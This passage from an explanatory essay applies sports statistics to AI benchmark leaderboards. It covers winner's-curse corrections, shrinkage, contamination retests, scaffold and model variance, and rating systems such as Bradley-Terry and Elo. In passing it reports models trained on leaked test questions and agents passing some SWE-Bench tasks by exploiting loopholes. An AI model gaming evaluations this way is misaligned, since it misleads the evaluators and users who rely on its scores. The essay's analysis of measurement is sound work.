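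The other test was a simulation in which they knew every entry's true score. They fitted it to SWE-bench Verified and made some tasks harder for all entries, so that luck was correlated across entries. The correction reduced the winner's average excess from 1.41 points to 0.21, but it reduced the root mean square error only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. This is because subtracting the average excess doesn't account for whether a particular winner had more or less luck than usual.

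The correction can also lower a top score that doesn't need it. When the true scores were 50% and 60%, there was almost no excess to remove, but the method still subtracted 0.18 points on average. It also corrects only for selection among the entries on the leaderboard. If a developer tested ten variants and submitted one, the other nine are missing from the grid, and the method can't remove their effect on the score.

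### Why the baseball calculation needs changing

Baseball analysts decide how far to shrink a record toward the average by subtracting the variance expected from coin flips from the observed variance. This method subtracts too much when applied unchanged to a benchmark.

Take a group of models that score near 78% on 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points between them. (These figures are illustrative.) The observed variance is 4.84 squared points, and the coin-flip formula gives 3.43 for luck:

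reliability = (4.84 − 3.43)/4.84 = 0.29.

But 3.43 is the variance of one model's score over many possible sets of tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, all the models score higher and the differences between them hardly change. The 4.84 does not include this shared luck, so the analyst should not subtract it.

The right amount follows from the fact that the variance of a set of scores is half the average squared difference between two of them. For models of similar accuracy, the difference between two results on the same question has a variance of about p(1 − p). Luck therefore adds only half of the coin-flip variance to the spread:

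reliability = (4.84 − 1.72)/4.84 = 0.65.

In general, the amount to subtract is (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/n. With every model's result on every question, an analyst can calculate it by averaging the variance of the difference between two models' scores over all pairs, then halving the average. In baseball the correlation is slightly negative, because a team that wins by luck gives its opponent a loss. In a league of 30 teams this changes the luck variance by only about 3%, so analysts can ignore it.

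The unchanged formula would shrink a score of 82% in this group to 79.2%, while the corrected one would shrink it to 80.6%. The corrected estimate describes how the model compares with the others in the group. On another 500 tasks, the whole group's scores could rise or fall together, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so a forecast of the score itself needs a wider interval.

### Which group to shrink toward

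RULER estimates how much the first-placed entry's score is overstated on average, whichever entry that is, without assuming how skill is distributed. Shrinkage gives an estimate for a particular model, but the analyst has to choose the group whose average the score is moved toward. The two methods agree in simple cases. For example, if ten models are equally good, the reliability is zero, so shrinkage moves the winner's score all the way to the average, which on average removes the same 1.09 standard errors.

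Shrinkage can remove much less of the winner's excess than RULER when its prior is fitted to too broad a group. In their simulation, Xu and colleagues fitted the prior for a form of shrinkage to all 173 entries. It removed only 22% of the excess, compared with 85% for RULER, probably because the entries ranged from weak to very strong and luck looked negligible beside the differences in skill. The fit also ignored the correlation between entries.

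A leaderboard's older entries are a poor comparison group for a new frontier model. Its developer had the benefit of later methods and probably wouldn't have released it without some improvement, so the model is not a random draw from those entries. The table compares four possible groups for a model that scores 82% on 500 tasks. The values in the second and third columns are invented, and those in the last column come from the shrinkage formula with a luck variance of 1.72.

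| Group | Expected score | Standard deviation of true scores (points) | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All entries on the leaderboard | 55% | 15 | 81.8% |
| Models released in the last six months | 78% | 1.8 | 80.6% |
| The model's predecessor plus a typical improvement | 80% | 2 | 81.4% |
| Prediction from the model's scores on other benchmarks | 79% | 3 | 81.5% |

Using all entries prevents the analyst from picking a convenient group, but it barely changes the estimate. Recent models are closer to the new model's actual rivals. The analyst should select them by release date, because the ten highest scorers would be chosen partly for their luck. Even a group selected by date will lower the estimate for a real breakthrough too far, much as the 1970 batting averages did for Roberto Clemente.

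Starting from the predecessor's score is like forecasting a hitter from his own career, and it accounts for progress between versions. But few model families have enough versions tested under the same conditions to show how much improvement varies from one version to the next. The predecessor's score also contains luck, which the analyst has to add to the uncertainty.

If the new model has scores on other benchmarks, the prediction based on them has the strongest case because it uses separate evidence about that model. A breakthrough would raise those scores too, and the luck in them is mostly unrelated to the luck on this benchmark. The prediction works less well for a model that is unusually good at one kind of task, and it is less accurate if questions from the other benchmarks have leaked.

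### Telling luck from leaked questions

A top model may also score lower on new questions because the old ones had leaked into its training data. Luck and leakage produce different patterns when an evaluator retests every model on the leaderboard.

| Cause | Expected change on new questions |
| --- | --- |
| Luck | High scorers fall and low scorers rise, in proportion to their distance from the average |
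| Leak that helped a few models | Those models fall, wherever they ranked |
| Leak that helped all models equally | All fall by about the same amount |
| Harder new questions | All fall by about the same amount |

If only luck is involved, a model that scored 82% in the illustrative group should fall to 80.6% on a retest, relative to the others, and one that scored 74% should rise to 75.4%. Individual scores will vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, because each model's true skill is uncertain and the retest is also subject to luck. A model would have to fall about 3.4 points more than predicted before leakage became a better explanation than luck, and in a table of 30 models, one or two will probably miss their predictions by that much anyway.

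The last two rows of the table look the same, so an evaluator needs some models that cannot have seen the old questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) had such models as a baseline. It used existing results for 47 public models on four benchmarks, each in three versions: the original questions, paraphrases, and newly written equivalents. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, even the baseline models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, because rewording the wrong endings had made the questions harder. Without the baseline, that drop would have looked like extensive leakage.

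They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one of these models dropped 17 places when the paraphrases replaced the originals. A model trained only on the legitimate practice questions did not drop. This check did not detect models trained on the paraphrases, but the newly written questions did.

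The ranking of the public models barely changed, with a correlation to the original order of 0.997 on the paraphrases and 0.972 on the new questions. Only 3 of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed a leak specific to that model on both sets of questions. The clearest was Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K. Relative to the typical model, it did 16 points better on the original questions than on the paraphrases, and 6 points better than on the new ones. Leaks may have raised many scores, but mostly by similar amounts.

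Those correlations are less reassuring for the top of a current leaderboard. The 47 models are several generations old and range from weak to strong, so a few swaps among the leaders would hardly affect the correlation. On HellaSwag alone, the correlation fell to 0.862 with new questions. Only new questions can test for the winner's curse, because paraphrases keep the content of the originals, and a model that benefited from a lucky mix of topics would keep most of that benefit.

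*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a smaller retest, in which the accuracy of six models on 100 MMLU questions dropped by an average of 7.0 points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly. In both law and ethics, the drop was 19.8 points. A separate search had found high rates of leaked questions in those two subjects, which supports leakage as an explanation. But there were only about 17 questions per subject, and indirectly worded questions may be harder even without leakage.

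### Leakage on SWE-bench Verified

Leakage has probably inflated scores on SWE-bench Verified by much more than luck has. *BenchChecker* (2026) presents a tool for detecting leaked tasks in program-repair benchmarks, and reports that excluding the tasks it flagged lowered the scores of the top ten entries by up to 11.8% of their original value. For an entry near 78%, that is about nine points, ten times RULER's adjustment for the leaders. Scores fell by more than 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours and by less than 10% on shorter ones. Seven of the ten entries used models from the Claude 4 family, and their scores all fell by between 8% and 11%. Leakage that affected entries this similarly would inflate their scores more than it changed their order.

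OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons to switch to another benchmark, leakage and faulty tests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected some correct solutions.

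That comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks. Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.0% on the Vals AI list in September 2026, failed 15 tasks in total, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have seen the original fixes and reproduced the details the tests require, or it may have inferred those details from the surrounding code. The maintainers may also have repaired some of the tests by then.

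These checks looked for signs that models remembered the old tasks. A retest would instead give the same models new tasks of the same kind, in the same scaffold. Future retests could draw on *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, because experts wrote its 100 tasks from scratch and its developers keep 76 of them private. But a model's score there isn't directly comparable to its score on SWE-bench Verified, since the tasks differ in kind and difficulty.

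Loopholes in the tasks can also cause a fall limited to particular models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reviewed 731 public tasks and found some that an agent could pass by cheating. It repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. A model that had used such loopholes would score lower on the repaired version even if it had never seen any of the tasks.

New questions may also fail to reveal that a developer has trained a model for one type of question. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar prompts. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture. LMArena objects that an AI model judged these comparisons, so they do not show how human voters would judge them. If the gain is real, it would probably persist on new prompts from the same users,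 because the model has learned what those users tend to ask and prefer, and detecting it would take a different kind of question.

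## Evidence from crossing models with scaffolds and conditions

Even if a model does as well on new questions as on old ones, part of its score may come from the scaffold it ran in both times. To find out, the evaluator has to run the same model in several scaffolds and several models in the same scaffold, which is called a crossed design. Sports schedules similarly cross players with ballparks and teammates, and analysts rely on this crossing for two standard adjustments, park factors in baseball and adjusted plus-minus in basketball.

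### Park factors

Baseball fields differ in size, altitude and weather, so teams score more runs in some than in others. A park factor compares the games a team plays at home with the games it plays elsewhere:

park factor = (runs per game by both teams at home) / (runs per game by both teams away)

The same team plays in all of these games, against similar opponents, so its strength largely cancels. Suppose the two teams together average 10 runs at home and 8 away, which gives a park factor of 10/8 = 1.25. A hitter on that team plays half of his games at home, so the average factor for his season is (1.25 + 1)/2 = 1.125. If he produced 90 runs, the analyst would credit him with 90/1.125 = 80.

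The factor is itself partly luck. If the total runs in a game have a standard deviation of 4.5, an average over 81 games has a standard error of 0.5, and the factor of 1.25 has a standard error of about 0.10. Analysts therefore average several seasons or shrink the factor toward 1.

A single factor also applies the same adjustment to every hitter, but a short fence in right field helps left-handed hitters more because they tend to hit the ball in that direction. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the condition depends on who is competing.

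### Adjusted plus-minus

A basketball player's plus-minus depends on his teammates and opponents as well as on him. Adjusted plus-minus uses regression to separate them. The analyst divides every game into stints, which are stretches without a substitution, and fits

yᵢ = b + Σⱼ xᵢⱼβⱼ + eᵢ.

Here yᵢ is the home team's scoring margin per 100 possessions in stint i, and b is the home advantage. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if player j is on the court for the home team, −1 if on the court for the visitors, and 0 if on the bench. The coefficient βⱼ estimates how much player j adds to his team's margin when the other nine players stay the same. Least squares finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors, usually with more weight on longer stints.

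If teammates A and B always play together, their x values are identical in every stint. Raising A's coefficient by 5 and lowering B's by 5 would leave every prediction unchanged, so the data determine only the sum of their coefficients.

If they occasionally play apart, the regression has a unique answer but an unstable one. Suppose A and B share n stints and each plays m stints without the other. If luck has variance σ² per stint and the analyst already knows everyone else's effect, then

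Var(estimated βA − estimated βB) = 2σ²/m.

The number of shared stints, n, does not appear, so a thousand more stints together would not improve the estimate of which player is better, though they would improve the estimate of the pair's combined value.

Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty for large coefficients. It minimizes

Σᵢ(yᵢ − predictionᵢ)² + λΣⱼβⱼ²,

and in matrix form the solution is β = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy. Without λ, two identical columns make XᵀX impossible to invert. With any λ above zero, the inverse exists. The penalty is a form of shrinkage. If only one player's coefficient were unknown, ridge regression would multiply the least-squares estimate by n/(n + λ), the same weight that a baseball analyst gives to a team's record.

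For A and B, ridge regression multiplies the sum of their coefficients by (2n + m)/(2n + m + λ) and the difference by m/(m + λ). Suppose they share n = 100 stints with a margin of +8, and each plays m = 10 stints without the other, in which A's margin is +6 and B's is +2. Least squares estimates their coefficients as 6 and 2. With λ = 50, ridge regression keeps 81% of the sum but only 17% of the difference, so its estimates are 3.6 and 2.9. If they had never played apart, it would have estimated 3.2 for each. Equal shares are a sensible guess when the data cannot distinguish two players, but they would badly underrate a star who always plays alongside a weak teammate.

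### When a model's score can be separated from its scaffold's

When a company tests its model only in its own scaffold, the model's effect can't be separated from the scaffold's, just as the effects of two teammates who never play apart can't be separated. Hardy, Azam and colleagues show in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that a chain of shared scaffolds solves this problem if the two effects add up, so not every model has to run in every scaffold. Suppose model A scores 70% in its own scaffold and 68% in a second one, where model B scores 60%. In a third scaffold, B scores 66% and model C scores 71%. A is 8 points better than B, and C is 5 points better than B, so A should be 3 points better than C, although C has the higher published score. If no chain connects two models, no statistical method can compare them without further assumptions.

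Each link adds luck to the comparison. The calculation also fails if the third scaffold suits C particularly well. Estimating how common such interactions are requires results from several models, all run in the same several scaffolds.

### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory puts all the error in a score into one term. In 1972 the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published a book on generalizability theory, which splits the error according to the conditions of measurement. For a school essay, those conditions might be the topic and the teacher who marks it. The analyst first decides what to rank, then which conditions the ranking should hold across. Lasting differences between the things being ranked count as signal, and anything that could change their order under other conditions counts as error.

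Hardy and colleagues applied the theory to AI agents. For a model's chance p of solving a task in a given scaffold, they fitted

log(p/(1 − p)) = average + task + model + scaffold + task×model + task×scaffold + model×scaffold.

The terms with a × are interactions. For example, the task×model term covers a model that is unusually good at one task. Each term varies around zero, and its variance is called a variance component. On this log-odds scale, the variance due to chance in a single attempt is π²/3, or about 3.29.

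Write M for the variance between models, MS for the model×scaffold interaction, TM for the task×model interaction and E for the remaining 3.29. If every model attempts the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds,

reliability for models = M / [M + TM/t + MS/s + E/(ts)].

The denominator excludes the main effects of tasks and scaffolds because a hard task or a poor scaffold lowers every model's score equally and leaves their order unchanged. Adding tasks reduces the second and fourth terms, but only adding scaffolds reduces the third.

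The table uses illustrative components: M = 1, MS = 0.5, TM = 2 and E = 3.29.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | Reliability for models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.87 |

With these components, 20 tasks in five scaffolds rank the models more reliably than unlimited tasks in two.

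A buyer choosing among complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, needs another formula. Write S for the variance between scaffolds and TS for the task×scaffold interaction. Then

reliability for systems = (M + S + MS) / [M + S + MS + (TM + TS + E)/t].

The scaffold's effect and its fit with the model now count as signal, because the buyer gets both. If S is 0.5 and TS is 2, the reliability for 50 tasks is 2/(2 + 7.29/50) = 0.93.

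### Reliable for systems, less so for models

Hardy and colleagues analyzed 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks are on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a group at Princeton runs. These nine include 54 models (counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model), 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks. The other 13 benchmarks come from a collection called the Harbor Index and contribute only three to eight tasks each, so Hardy and colleagues used them to check the pooled results.

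The table gives their estimates for the nine main benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Scaffolds tested | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models with unlimited tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
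| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, but their reliability for ranking models runs from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.097, on tau-bench Airline, and by only 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests the use of live websites.

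The published variance components reproduce the figures for models when s is 1, so these figures describe a ranking made with a single scaffold. Averaging over more scaffolds would help. If tasks were unlimited, the gain would follow the Spearman-Brown formula, with scaffolds in place of halves of a season. For GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, two scaffolds would raise the limit from 0.325 to 0.49, and five to 0.71.

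These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues also estimated the correlation between models' results in two different scaffolds on the same tasks. Their best estimate was 0.151, but the 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.577. The scaffolds are also not a random sample. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and these may differ more than the scaffolds a typical company would consider.

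The log-odds scale also makes some differences between models look larger than they would on a leaderboard. Every model scored below 10% on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. The difference between 1% and 3% is large in log-odds but small in percentage points, so a reliability of 0.811 does not mean the models' published scores are far apart.

Models can be ranked reliably even when their scores are unreliable. An easy set of tasks or a good scaffold could raise every model's score without changing their order. If a company deploys only models that solve at least 80% of tasks, this could lift every model over the threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that the models' scores were less reliable than their ranking on all nine benchmarks, and that the scores had near-zero reliability on several.

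### Pooling benchmarks

Each benchmark alone has few scaffolds, so Hardy and colleagues also fitted one model to all nine. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, but one general-purpose scaffold appears on eight, and nine models appear on all nine. These connect the results. The variance of a single attempt divided as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 29.9% |
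| Task | 29.7% |
| Remaining variation in a single attempt | 16.8% |
| Task×scaffold | 5.5% |
| Scaffold | 4.0% |
| Task×model | 4.0% |
| Model | 3.2% |
| Benchmark×scaffold | 3.1% |
| Other interactions involving the model | 3.9% |

Models and scaffolds contributed about equally, and the data could not show which mattered more. There was an 84% probability that the task×scaffold interaction was larger than the task×model interaction. Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks a model solves even if its total score stays about the same.

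Using several benchmarks reduces the effect of advantages that a model has only on a particular benchmark. On the log-odds scale, lasting differences between models had a variance of about 0.61, and with one scaffold, these benchmark-specific advantages added another 0.57. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would divide the 0.57 by nine. Hardy and colleagues project that this would raise the reliability for models from 0.44 to 0.75. Running everything in their data cost more than $47,000, while running 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost about $8,100 and give a reliability of 0.71.

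The pooled estimates agreed with model rankings on all four other benchmarks better than a simple average of scores did. The average Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.79 for the pooled estimates and 0.46 for the simple average. However, three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and no single improvement was statistically significant.

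Pooled reliability still depends on the quality of the benchmarks. CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, separated the models best, and dropping it reduced pooled reliability more than dropping any other benchmark.

### Experiments that cross models with scaffolds

Leaderboards collect whatever combinations people have tested. A few researchers have instead chosen the combinations themselves, and at first sight their results conflict.

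In *FromPitch2Board*, Zang (2026) had AI models manage simulated soccer clubs. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each ran in four scaffolds for 32 seasons. Every combination had the same starting conditions and random seeds, which allowed paired comparisons. Zang scored each combination by its points, measured in standard deviations of a simple rule-based manager's results. When the models had full control of the club, switching from a basic scaffold without memory to one built for programming (Pi, Claude Code or Codex) raised the score by 0.18 to 0.48. Switching from Flash to Pro in the same scaffold changed it by between −0.08 and +0.09.

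Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found almost the reverse. They ran three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific domains, for more than 25,000 runs in all, and estimated the models' reasoning ability with separate questions. Of the variance their statistical model explained, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%, the environment and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

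The choice of models and scaffolds explains much of the difference. Zang's two models came from the same company and performed about equally, while one of the four scaffolds was deliberately bare. The other three differed by at most 0.22. When Zang put four models in the basic scaffold, the gap between the best and worst was 0.68, larger than any scaffold gain. The worst was GPT-5.6, which took no action at 58% of its decision points. Ríos-García and colleagues compared GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and an open model in two scaffolds that both alternate between calling the model and running tools. A factor's share of the variance, like reliability, depends on how widely the sample varies.

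A factor that explains little of the variance can still have a meaningful effect. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports an experiment with three models in three scaffolds, in which the task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. If about half of the attempts succeeded, the variance in outcomes was 0.25. The scaffold's share of that is 0.00075, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between scaffolds. The model's share corresponds to 8.2 points. A difference of 2.7 points would reorder many leaderboards, although it explains almost nothing about whether any one attempt succeeds. The scaffold's effect also differed between models. One model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

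Coding scaffolds often affect token use more than scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the same model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was statistically significant. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Some of the smaller gaps in success rate may be noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that the score from a single run on SWE-bench Verified could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run.

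More elaborate scaffolds do not always help. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave four models 58 chains of programming requests, in which each request built on the code left by the previous one. No model had a higher success rate with any of three alternative scaffolds than with the minimal mini-SWE-agent. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke working features in 26% of the chains with mini-SWE-agent and in 36% to 62% with the alternatives.

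The scaffold matters most when it makes decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and cleans them. The original scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a script without any language model scored 96.8. The grader added to the problem by checking the records' format but not their contents. When Zhang and colleagues left the decisions to the models and graded the contents, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. In a test with seven models, changing only the scaffold or only the grader was not enough to separate the models.

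They also compared the four scaffolds supplied with tau-bench. Switching scaffolds changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it also changed the ranking of models. If a scaffold makes the decisions that a benchmark is meant to measure, they recommend either returning those decisions to the model or describing the score as the performance of the whole system.

### Crossing models with benchmarks and languages

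Evaluators can use the same approach for conditions other than scaffolds. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in up to 63 languages on 15 benchmarks, nine for knowledge and understanding and six for reasoning. It removed differences in the benchmarks' average difficulty before dividing up the variance.

| Source | Understanding | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
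| Benchmark×model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Model×language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Benchmark×language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Language | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Differences in how word-splitting affects each model | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Remaining variation | 6.3% | 13.8% |

The figure for language is small because the statistical model had already accounted for features such as a language's script and family. Before that adjustment, a language's scores typically differed from the average by 8 or 9 points.

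A model that did well on one understanding benchmark usually did well on the others, but this was much less true of reasoning benchmarks. If the benchmark×model interaction were the only source of error, a single understanding benchmark would rank the models with a reliability of 66.7/(66.7 + 13.6) = 0.83, and a single reasoning benchmark with a reliability of 12.7/(12.7 + 46.3) = 0.22. Reaching 0.83 would take about 18 reasoning benchmarks.

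The contrast may be partly due to the choice of benchmarks. Five of the nine understanding benchmarks are versions of MMLU, so models should rank similarly on them, while the reasoning set ranges from school mathematics to working out what a pronoun refers to. The choice of models does not explain the contrast, because both sets of results come from the same seven models. With only seven, the share attributed to models is also uncertain.

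### A park factor for computing resources

The closest AI counterpart to a park factor comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting stopped a task's environment as soon as it used more than the amount recommended for that task, and the loosest had no limit.

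| Setting | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | About 6 points higher |

Tripling the resources prevented many crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Beyond triple the resources, the score rose faster than the crashes fell, because the model could use methods that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, which needs fewer resources, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

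A single correction, like the park factor that baseball analysts divide by, would not work well here because the size of the effect differed between Claude models. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a standard set of data analysis packages and ran out of memory under a strict limit. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. A strict limit therefore favors some models, much as a short right-field fence favors left-handed hitters.

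Anthropic recommends doubting any lead of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their computing setups. That threshold comes mainly from one benchmark, and a lower one may be justified for tasks that need little memory. The threshold would not have helped with the most extreme setups, where the setup alone made a 6-point difference.

AI evaluators can also test every model under the same conditions, whereas baseball teams play in different parks. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to choose resources for version 4.0 that were generous enough not to affect the scores, and they gave every task a time limit of eight hours. Leading models now rarely reach that limit, although Claude Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens as Claude Opus 5, sometimes did.

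### Ranking the model or the system

Many evaluators argue that the deployed system should be ranked, because people use a model through some scaffold and companies increasingly develop the two together. Epoch AI's *Terminal Bench* page reports scores for combinations of model and agent because the agent can affect performance. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* says that measuring the best current abilities requires leading products such as Claude Code, even though the results are harder to reproduce. Vats and Golev recommend choosing a model and scaffold together, based on their success rate within a limit on cost and time.

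This argument is convincing for a buyer who will use the same combination, and the reliabilities above 0.93 support it. A company that will put the model into its own software needs results from several scaffolds, preferably including one like its own.

Giving every model the same scaffold removes the most obvious unfairness, but it does not make the comparison neutral. A scaffold tuned to one developer's models will help those models more than competing ones, and even a minimal scaffold may suit some models better than others. In Hardy and colleagues' table, the single-scaffold reliabilities, which apply to this kind of ranking, are below 0.55 on five of the nine benchmarks.

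Letting each developer use its best scaffold avoids penalizing a model for being tested with an unfamiliar scaffold, but it brings back the winner's curse. Suppose a developer tries five equally good scaffolds on 500 tasks, with scores near 78% and a correlation of 0.5 between any two sets of results. The highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. The developer could avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

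## Evidence from incomplete score tables: adjusting for the strength of the schedule

Few published AI results come from crossed designs. Developers report some benchmarks and skip others, independent evaluators add a few more scores, and old models are seldom tested on new benchmarks. The data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but include 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or 19%.

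A plain average over an incomplete score table favors models that took easier tests. Sports analysts face the same problem when teams play different opponents, and they correct for the strength of each team's schedule.

### Margins and opponents

The simple rating system, common in football and basketball, gives each team a rating in points:

rating = average margin of victory + average rating of its opponents

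Each opponent's rating depends on the ratings of its own opponents, so the analyst solves the equations for all teams at once. Only differences between ratings matter, so the analyst can set the league average to zero. Suppose four teams have played three games. P beat R by 10 points, Q beat S by 4, and S beat R by 9.

| Team | Average margin | Average rating of opponents | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
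| P | +10 | −8 | 2 |
| Q | +4 | +1 | 5 |
| R | −9.5 | +1.5 | −8 |
| S | +2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

P has the best margin, but Q has the best rating, because Q's opponent was 9 points better than P's.

These ratings are also a least-squares fit of a model that predicts each margin as rᵢ − rⱼ. The sum of squared errors is smallest when each team's errors add up to zero, and rearranging that condition gives the equation above. The method is therefore adjusted plus-minus applied to whole teams instead of players.

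The comparison of P with Q depends on all three games, so it includes the luck in each. If luck gives one game's margin a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between P and Q has a standard deviation of √3 × 12, or about 21 points, so Q's lead of 3 points is very weak evidence that Q is better than P.

### Bradley-Terry and Elo

Some contests have no meaningful margin. The Bradley-Terry model uses only wins and losses. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized in 1952. Each competitor has a strength γ, and

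P(i beats j) = γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ).

With u for the logarithm of γ, this becomes

log(p/(1 − p)) = uᵢ − uⱼ.

The odds multiply along a chain of matchups. If P beats R three times for every loss, and R beats Q twice for every loss, P should beat Q at odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

With the best-fitting strengths, each team's expected number of wins against the opponents it played equals its actual number of wins. So if two teams have the same record, the one with the easier schedule gets a lower strength. An undefeated team has no finite estimate, since a higher strength always fits its record better. Analysts usually add a prior, which keeps the estimate finite.

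Elo is a running version of the same model. After every game,

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)). A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. A player rated 1600 should beat one rated 1500 about 64% of the time, so with K = 20 the favorite gains 7.2 points for winning and loses 12.8 for losing. The term in brackets is the slope of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood for that one game, so each update is a small step toward the Bradley-Terry fit.

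Elo ratings depend on the order of the games and gradually discount old results, which suits people better than fixed versions of AI models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rating system of Game Arena, a platform where AI models play games against each other. The system fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the results together, then converts the estimated strengths to the Elo scale.

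### Questions as opponents

Item response theory has the same form, with questions as the opponents. In its simplest version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability p, where

log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b.

This equation is Bradley-Terry with a model and a question as the opponents. Two questions are never compared directly, but results from models that answered both put them on a common scale. The two-parameter version multiplies the right-hand side by a slope a. When a is large, the chance of success rises steeply as ability passes the question's difficulty b, so the question separates models just below b from those just above it.

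Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the two-parameter version to choose questions. They estimated difficulties and slopes on six benchmarks from the answers of 102 models, then tested checkpoints of six other models. The information that a question provides about ability is

a²p(1 − p),

which peaks when the test taker has a 50% chance. After every answer, the method re-estimates the checkpoint's ability and asks the most informative question left, much as the organizer of a Swiss tournament picks the next opponent.

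To test whether the estimates applied beyond the benchmark, the researchers used them to predict rankings on a second benchmark of the same skill. With 10 questions per benchmark, the predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of picking representative questions. On MMLU, the adaptive method beat random sampling while using a fiftieth as many questions. It also rarely selects questions with low slopes, which is useful because those questions were often mislabeled.

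### Linking two models through a third

The same approach works on whole benchmarks. Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark, model B only a hard one, and model C both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80% | – |
| B | – | 55% |
| C | 70% | 40% |

A is 10 points better than C, and B is 15 points better than C, so B leads A by 5 points. In log-odds, A's lead over C is

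log(80/20) − log(70/30) = 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54,

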